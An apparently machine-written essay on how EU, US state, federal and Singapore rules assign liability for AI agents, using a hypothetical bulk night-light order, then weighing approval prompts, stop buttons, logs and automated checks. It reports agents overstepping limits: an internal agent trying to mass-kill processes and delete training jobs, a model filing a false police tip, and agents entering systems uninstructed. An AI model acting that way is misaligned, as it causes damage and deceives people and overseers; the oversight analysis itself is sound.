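In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. Two years later the governor signed a narrower replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

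Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state who "deploys" a covered technology, but it doesn't define "deploys". The definition of covered technology matters more, because it includes only technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about an individual's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. If the shop were in Denver, its order for night-lights wouldn't involve such a decision, so nobody would count as the agent's developer or deployer under the law.

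If the shop used the agent to rank job applicants, the law would cover the agent and the shop would become a deployer. The shop would have to tell applicants that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of rejecting one, explain the technology's role. The rejected applicant could correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the shop would have to offer if commercially reasonable.

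If the vendor had sold the agent only for buying stock, the result under Colorado's law differs from the result under Article 25. Colorado doesn't count a business as a developer if it develops a system for its own internal use, so the shop would probably be only a deployer. The vendor is a developer only if it made or sold a covered technology, and it could argue that it didn't, because the shop changed the agent's use. The laboratory isn't a developer if it didn't know that its model had become part of such a system. One sentence from an employee could therefore give the Lyon shop the duties of a provider, while in Denver the agent could have a deployer but no developer.

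For discrimination claims, the Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, marketed or configured it. The law also generally voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discrimination, so a developer with more bargaining power usually can't pass its share of the liability to the deployer.

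Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and must normally allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The law doesn't affect other claims, including product liability, and using an automated system doesn't excuse a business from them. So the burned customer could sue in Denver as if a human buyer had chosen the lights.

### California's two rules

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, uses the word "operator" for companion chatbots rather than AI agents. It defines the operator as the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The person who starts the conversation is only the user. The state's car statute does nearly the reverse, treating whoever engages an empty car's self-driving system as the operator and the company that built the car as the manufacturer.

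SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations, so nobody in the night-light example is an operator under the law. The vendor might be an operator if it offered a version of its agent that chatted with lonely customers every evening.

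The other rule is broader. Under AB 316, also in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't blame it for the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The laboratory developed the model, the vendor modified it or developed a system on top of it, and the shop used the result. If the customer sued all three in California, none could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously.

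AB 316 prevents the vendor and the shop from shifting the blame to the agent, but it doesn't decide who pays. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was more at fault. The vendor may say that the shop should have tested the lights, and the shop may say that the vendor should have limited the size of orders.

### Agents in the law of agency

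In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a human buyer ordered 2,000 night-lights in a shop's name, the shop would normally have to pay, and Schneier sees no reason to excuse the shop when software places the order.

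Schneier cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers.

The analogy works well for a chatbot on a company's own website, but less well for the night-lights. The employee had asked for 200, so the shop can say it never authorised the rest. With a human buyer, a court would usually ask whether the seller had reason to believe the buyer had authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, expects American courts to ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct. A seller that regularly receives orders from the shop's account could reasonably believe the shop had authorised this one, unless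 the quantity was plainly absurd for a small shop.

Agency law can also make the vendor responsible. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its tool. Under that theory, Workday could be directly liable alongside its customers. The decision doesn't establish that Workday did anything wrong.

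An agent may also need permission from the owner of the website where it shops. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from Perplexity, which had logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. The users' permission wasn't enough, because Amazon hadn't authorised the access. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in June. If that reasoning holds, an agent that a shop has authorised to buy night-lights could still have no right to use the wholesaler's website.

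### The federal debate in late 2026

No general US federal statute names the operator or deployer of an AI agent. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

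That leaves open who the creator is. Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report, says it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is responsible. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something for which a human could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

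Weil's warning applies more to some harms than others. If an agent steals data without being told to, prosecutors may find nobody who had the required intent. In the night-light case, the injured customer could sue several parties, and ordinary product liability doesn't depend on their intent. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) considers the remaining gaps especially large for model developers.

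Two proposals in Congress would place liability on developers, whereas Schneier would start with the business that deploys the agent. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Hawley–Murphy bill would probably change nothing for the night-lights, because no hacking was involved. Under Trahan's draft, the result could depend on whether "developer" meant the laboratory, the vendor or both.

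### Singapore's framework and the laboratories' vocabulary

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary, so it creates no statutory role or penalty. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, and to divide responsibility clearly among their own staff and with outside suppliers such as model developers and vendors. It also covers employees who use agents in their daily work, whom the EU definitions leave out.

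To follow the framework, the shop would decide before the first order who sets the agent's budget, who approves a new supplier and what the vendor must explain. If the shop ignored the framework, a court in Singapore would still decide the case under ordinary contract and negligence law, but it might consider the framework when judging what a careful business would have done.

AI companies' own terms can mislead anyone who reads their policies alongside a statute. Anthropic, for example, uses "operator" for a business or individual that builds a product or service on its model, and "user" for the person who interacts with that product. If the laboratory in the example were Anthropic, the vendor would be the operator and the employee would be the user. Anthropic uses the term to decide whose instructions its model should follow. It doesn't affect who is an operator under the AI Act, which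 would also treat the laboratory as one.

### The night-light order under each law

| Law or policy | Laboratory | Vendor | Shop | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of the AI system | Deployer | None |
| EU product liability, for the agent | Probably manufacturer of a component | Manufacturer | None | None |
| EU product liability, for the night-light | None | None | Importer | None |
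| Colorado, from 2027 | None | None | None | None |
| California, companion chatbots | None | None | None | None |
| California, AB 316 | Developed the AI | Developed or modified it | Used it | Arguably used it |
| US federal law | No specific role | No specific role | No specific role | No specific role |
| Singapore's voluntary framework | Model developer | Outside supplier | Organisation deploying the agent | User |
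| Anthropic's vocabulary | The model's developer | Operator | No separate role | User |

No law in the table gives the AI agent a legal role. Florida, Michigan and Texas gave one to a car's driving system because traffic codes impose duties on a driver. Commercial law has few duties that only a purchasing clerk can perform, so legislators have had less reason to give software the clerk's legal role.

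The employee's position is the least settled. The AI Act gives her no role, and Colorado's law would place its duties on the shop rather than on her, even if she had asked the agent to rank applicants. But AB 316 covers anyone who "used" the AI, and she typed the request. A customer is unlikely to sue her, since the shop has more money and is generally responsible for its employees' work. Her employer might still blame her, especially if it can't tell from the vendor's software whether she mistyped the quantity or the agent changed it.

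## Do the AI definitions reward the same design choices?

The shop's employee in Lyon might have caught the mistake if the purchasing agent had shown her the order for €8,000 of night-lights, 2,000 in all, from a seller with no safety documents before placing it. An approval prompt like this, which asks a person to permit an action before the agent takes it, could protect the shop because she might refuse. It could also protect the vendor, which would have a record of her consent if she clicked "approve" without reading.

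### Approval prompts and takeover requests

An approval prompt puts a person under less time pressure than a takeover request does, because a car keeps moving while its driver responds, whereas an agent can usually wait. The person approving also doesn't have to take over the work, since the agent carries on once it has an answer. But an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times a day, while a driver might get one takeover request in a trip.

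The best figures on how people respond to so many prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Its users approve 97% of requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Neither figure proves much by itself. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a plan because she prefers another method rather than because she sees a danger.

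Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with one showing a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers risked less than a programmer working on her own files. But the risk was equally low at the start and end of a session, so it doesn't explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

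Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

### The cost of 200 approvals an hour

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and the employee needs 10 seconds to read and approve each one. The figures are invented. Her approvals take

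200 × 10 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

of every hour. She reaches her fiftieth prompt after 15 minutes, the point from which Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20. If she supervised two agents, the approvals would take 67 minutes an hour, which is impossible. A developer therefore has a reason to ask for fewer, broader approvals even if it never thinks about liability.

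The table compares four designs. The third uses an estimate from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that about 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models are irreversible.

| When the agent asks | Her time per hour | What the record shows about the 2,000 night-lights |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action, 10 seconds each | 33 minutes | She approved the order, among 199 other actions |
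| Once per task, for 10 tasks at a minute each | 10 minutes | She approved a plan, which may or may not have stated the quantity |
| Before irreversible actions only, at a minute each | 1.6 minutes | She approved the order, if the software classed it as irreversible |
| Never, within a spending limit set in advance | None | The shop allowed any purchase below the limit |

The first design gives the vendor the most clicks to cite as approval, but it makes the employee least likely to catch the mistake. The third gives her time to read, but relies on the vendor's software to decide when to ask. If the seller accepts returns, the software might treat the order as reversible and place it without asking her. The vendor would then have no click to cite, so it has a reason to make the software ask about any large order.

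A spending limit of €1,000 would have blocked the order for 2,000 lights and allowed the intended one for 200, which cost €800. It would have saved the shop money without taking up any of the employee's time. But it would not have protected the customer whose hand was burned, because an order for 200 lights without safety documents would still have gone through. The vendor can also say that the shop authorised anything the agent bought below the limit.

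In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans, replacing most approval prompts. The check reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. This fallback is the closest thing in an agent to a car's takeover request, because the software returns decisions to a person when it can't make progress.

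Having a person review commands after the automated check might add little. In the experiment, testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the check alone. But an approver who saw only a few doubtful commands a day would probably do better than the testers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on oversight and logs cover only high-risk systems. From December 2027, they would apply to a version of the agent sold for ranking job applicants, but not to the version that buys stock. For the ranking version, the vendor would be the provider and the shop would be the deployer.

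The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. These people must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

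The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the two articles, the vendor could either build a screen that shows the shop's manager an applicant's CV before she can reject him, or write in the manual that managers must read every CV. Writing the instruction is cheaper, and if the manager doesn't read one, the shop is in breach. Carmakers also tell drivers to stay alert in their terms of use, but Article 26 makes following the instructions a legal duty.

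The provider can't rely on the manual alone to ensure human oversight. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, and people must in practice be able to override and stop the system. But the article doesn't specify how much of the oversight the provider has to build.

Vendors already pass some of this work to their customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 leading agents. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules and left customers to tell people they were dealing with an AI. Contract terms that pass on this work can shift losses between the vendor and the customer but, like carmakers' terms, can't bind outsiders such as a rejected applicant.

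The Act requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people at a distance by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. For other high-risk uses, the provider decides whether to include approval prompts.

| Part of the interface | Counterpart in a car | Who can build it | Who can use or read it | EU duty for high-risk systems |
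|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Takeover request | Vendor; the laboratory can train the model to ask | Employee | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Stop button | Disengage switch | Vendor | Employee or the shop's administrator | Provider must make a safe halt possible |
| Activity log | Vehicle recorder | Vendor; the laboratory can log requests to its model | Vendor, and the shop if the vendor gives it access | Provider must make logging possible; whoever controls the logs keeps them |
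| Dashboard for many agents | Remote console | Vendor | The shop's administrator | Provider must make monitoring possible; deployer assigns trained people |

The shop can build almost none of this. It can choose settings, restrict the agent's access to the shop's accounts and decide who supervises. A car owner is in a similar position but can also brake.

### Stopping an agent

Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". This resembles the minimal risk condition in car law, but many of an agent's tasks have no safe stopping point partway through. If the employee stops the purchasing agent after it has cancelled the contract with the shop's old wholesaler but before it has signed one with the new wholesaler, the shop may run out of stock, so it would be safer to let the agent finish.

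A developer can avoid some of these problems by making the agent sign the new contract first. Databases have a more general solution, the transaction, which either completes or leaves the data as it was. But nobody can take back an email that a customer has read, and a payment to a fraudulent seller may be impossible to recover.

The other difficulty is that agents work quickly. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who answers the phone can miss a whole task. A single command can also do a lot of damage. Inside Anthropic, the agent once tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Had they run, much of the damage would have been done before a person could notice and press a stop button. A driver who brakes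 late can still reduce the force of a crash, so a disengage control is more useful in a car than in an agent that works this fast.

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. They also approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

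Users' reasons for interrupting make that conclusion less certain. In about a third of cases, they wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly routine interventions, which show that people watch some of the time but not that they would notice a dangerous action in the 45 seconds available. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely those users watch.

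Not every agent has a documented stop control, either. Staufer and colleagues found one for 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could work autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents together or withdraw them from use. Agents without a documented stop control may still have one. Nevada, Florida and California required an accessible switch in self-driving cars as early as 2012, before the cars were on sale, whereas agents were on sale for years before Article 14's stop button was due to become compulsory.

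### Who can read an agent's log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Unlike UN Regulation 157 for cars, Article 12 lists the required entries only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the data that produced a match and the people who checked the match. The vendor of a hiring agent therefore has some freedom to decide whether to store how long a manager spent on each applicant.

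Under Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A vendor that stores the logs on its own servers must therefore preserve them, and neither article gives the shop a right to a copy. If the vendor stores them in the shop's account, the shop must preserve them and can use them against the vendor. The Act also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose but, unlike Germany's recorder law for cars, sets no fixed extension after an incident.

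The laboratory often sees less than the vendor. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. In the night-light example, the laboratory could have the request in which its model chose the seller but not know that it was part of the same task as the employee's instruction to buy 200. The vendor could connect the two. The shop's access to this information would depend on the product. Of the agents in the index, 10 showed detailed records of their actions, six showed summaries, and 12 offered either no monitoring of use or only a warning when a customer reached a usage limit.

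This imbalance extends to safety information generally. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do and little about managing risk. In the following year's index, 135 of 240 safety entries were empty.

Deployers may not be ready to use the logs they do control. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping rules but often can't prove that the rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. It also says that to prove oversight, a company needs a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened, not just an organizational chart. Businesses therefore have a reason to insist on logs they can export, which few car buyers would think to ask for.

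A company can hold the records without reviewing them, as Uber did with its cabin videos. In July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website during testing. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The White House then warned AI companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification, Stanciuc reports.

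People outside the company also need to know whose agent they are dealing with, but agents have no equivalent of drones' remote identification rules. Only seven of the 30 agents published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognize them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from.

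### Dashboards and remote consoles

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, explains that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or in parallel. A business with many agents needs something closer to a robotaxi company's remote console, where software selects which problems to send to a person.

If each agent takes 1.6 minutes of a supervisor's time per hour, as in the third design above, 37 agents would fill her whole hour. Her work would also be more varied than a remote assistant's, since one agent might ask about a refund and the next about a wholesaler's contract. But an agent can usually wait for her answer without blocking traffic or running down a battery.

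Waiting doesn't help when many agents make the same mistake without asking. If the laboratory updates its model and the agents stop checking safety documents as a result, all 37 may start buying unsafe goods at the same time. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary support" but, unlike the FAA's proposed Part 108 for drones, doesn't limit how many systems one person may supervise.

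Some dashboards also separate the person who designs the supervision from the work being supervised. On HubSpot's platform for building business agents, actions require approval by default, but a customer can set agents to start automatically when data changes and run without approval. The person who configured the agent months earlier may be the only one who made a decision about it. If the agent makes an error, HubSpot and the customer can each plausibly say that the other was better placed to prevent it.

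### Can a human approver keep a system outside the law?

Early car laws gave companies a reason to keep a supervising driver, because a car that needed monitoring could fall outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle. By contrast, under the European Commission's draft AI guidelines of May 2026, human involvement wouldn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A vendor also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring system into several linked agents, because the agents would be assessed together.

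California's privacy regulations on automated decisions are closer to the old car laws. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". National Law Review notes that a business with enough human involvement can use the same technology without the compliance work.

The regulations make this harder to exploit than California's car rules as Uber read them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who rejects 200 applicants by clicking through an agent's list doesn't qualify. If she spends five minutes on each applicant, the review takes almost 17 hours, and the employer has to decide whether that costs less than complying.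 A vendor that wants to sell to such employers has a reason to show the manager the CV beside the score and to record that she opened it.

### The case for the analogy

The analogy with cars is closest for a hiring agent under the EU rules. Suppose the vendor's manual requires managers to read every CV, the agent presents its rejections for approval, and a manager approves 300 of them in 20 minutes, or four seconds each. A rejected applicant complains of discrimination. The vendor can use its log to show that a trained person with authority approved the rejection, and its manual to show that she ignored her instructions. The manager resembles the driver who must watch an automated car for hours without a lapse, and the experiments on blame suggest that people may judge her harshly.

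The vendor wrote the instructions, designed the prompt and chose what to log. If those choices reduce the share of losses it expects to bear, they also give it less reason to improve the ranking software, just as a log of the driver's hands gave the carmaker less reason to buy a better camera. The applicant can't correct this by buying a safer product, because the employer chose the software.

The same log could hurt the vendor, however, because it would show that managers routinely spend four seconds on a decision. A vendor that knew this would struggle to call the prompt effective oversight. It is also harder for other vendors to claim ignorance now that Anthropic has published its 97% figure.

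### The case against it

Anthropic's own conduct is the best evidence against the view that developers mainly want a person to blame. If they did, the approval prompt would be ideal, because it costs almost nothing and records the user's consent to every command. Anthropic replaced it by default with a check that the company has to run itself and can't blame on the user when it fails. Its motives were partly commercial, since business users of the new mode complete about 25% more code changes, but the benefits still outweighed the loss of the recorded approvals.

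Businesses can also bargain in ways that car buyers can't. Anthropic at first left the automated check off for its largest business customers so that their administrators could review it. Administrators can also choose one setting for everyone or turn the check off. No carmaker lets a customer redesign the takeover request. A small shop in Lyon has less leverage than a corporation, but it can switch vendors more cheaply than a driver can change cars.

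Most uses of agents also require no permit, whereas Uber and Tesla had a permit requirement to avoid when they described their cars as driver assistance. The vendor of a purchasing agent needs no licence whether a person approves every order or none, so it doesn't have to design the agent to fit a legal category. In the EU, the nearest equivalent to a permit will be the formal assessment of high-risk systems, and adding a human approver doesn't exempt a system from it.

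The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different victims. When a coding agent deletes files, they usually belong to the customer who chose the agent, so that customer has good reason to demand a control that works. A hiring agent that rejects the wrong person harms an applicant who, like the moped rider, had no say in its use. Nearly all the published figures on approvals and interruptions come from programmers, and coding is the use in which agent developers have the least to gain from shifting blame. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how vendors will design the manager's "reject" button.
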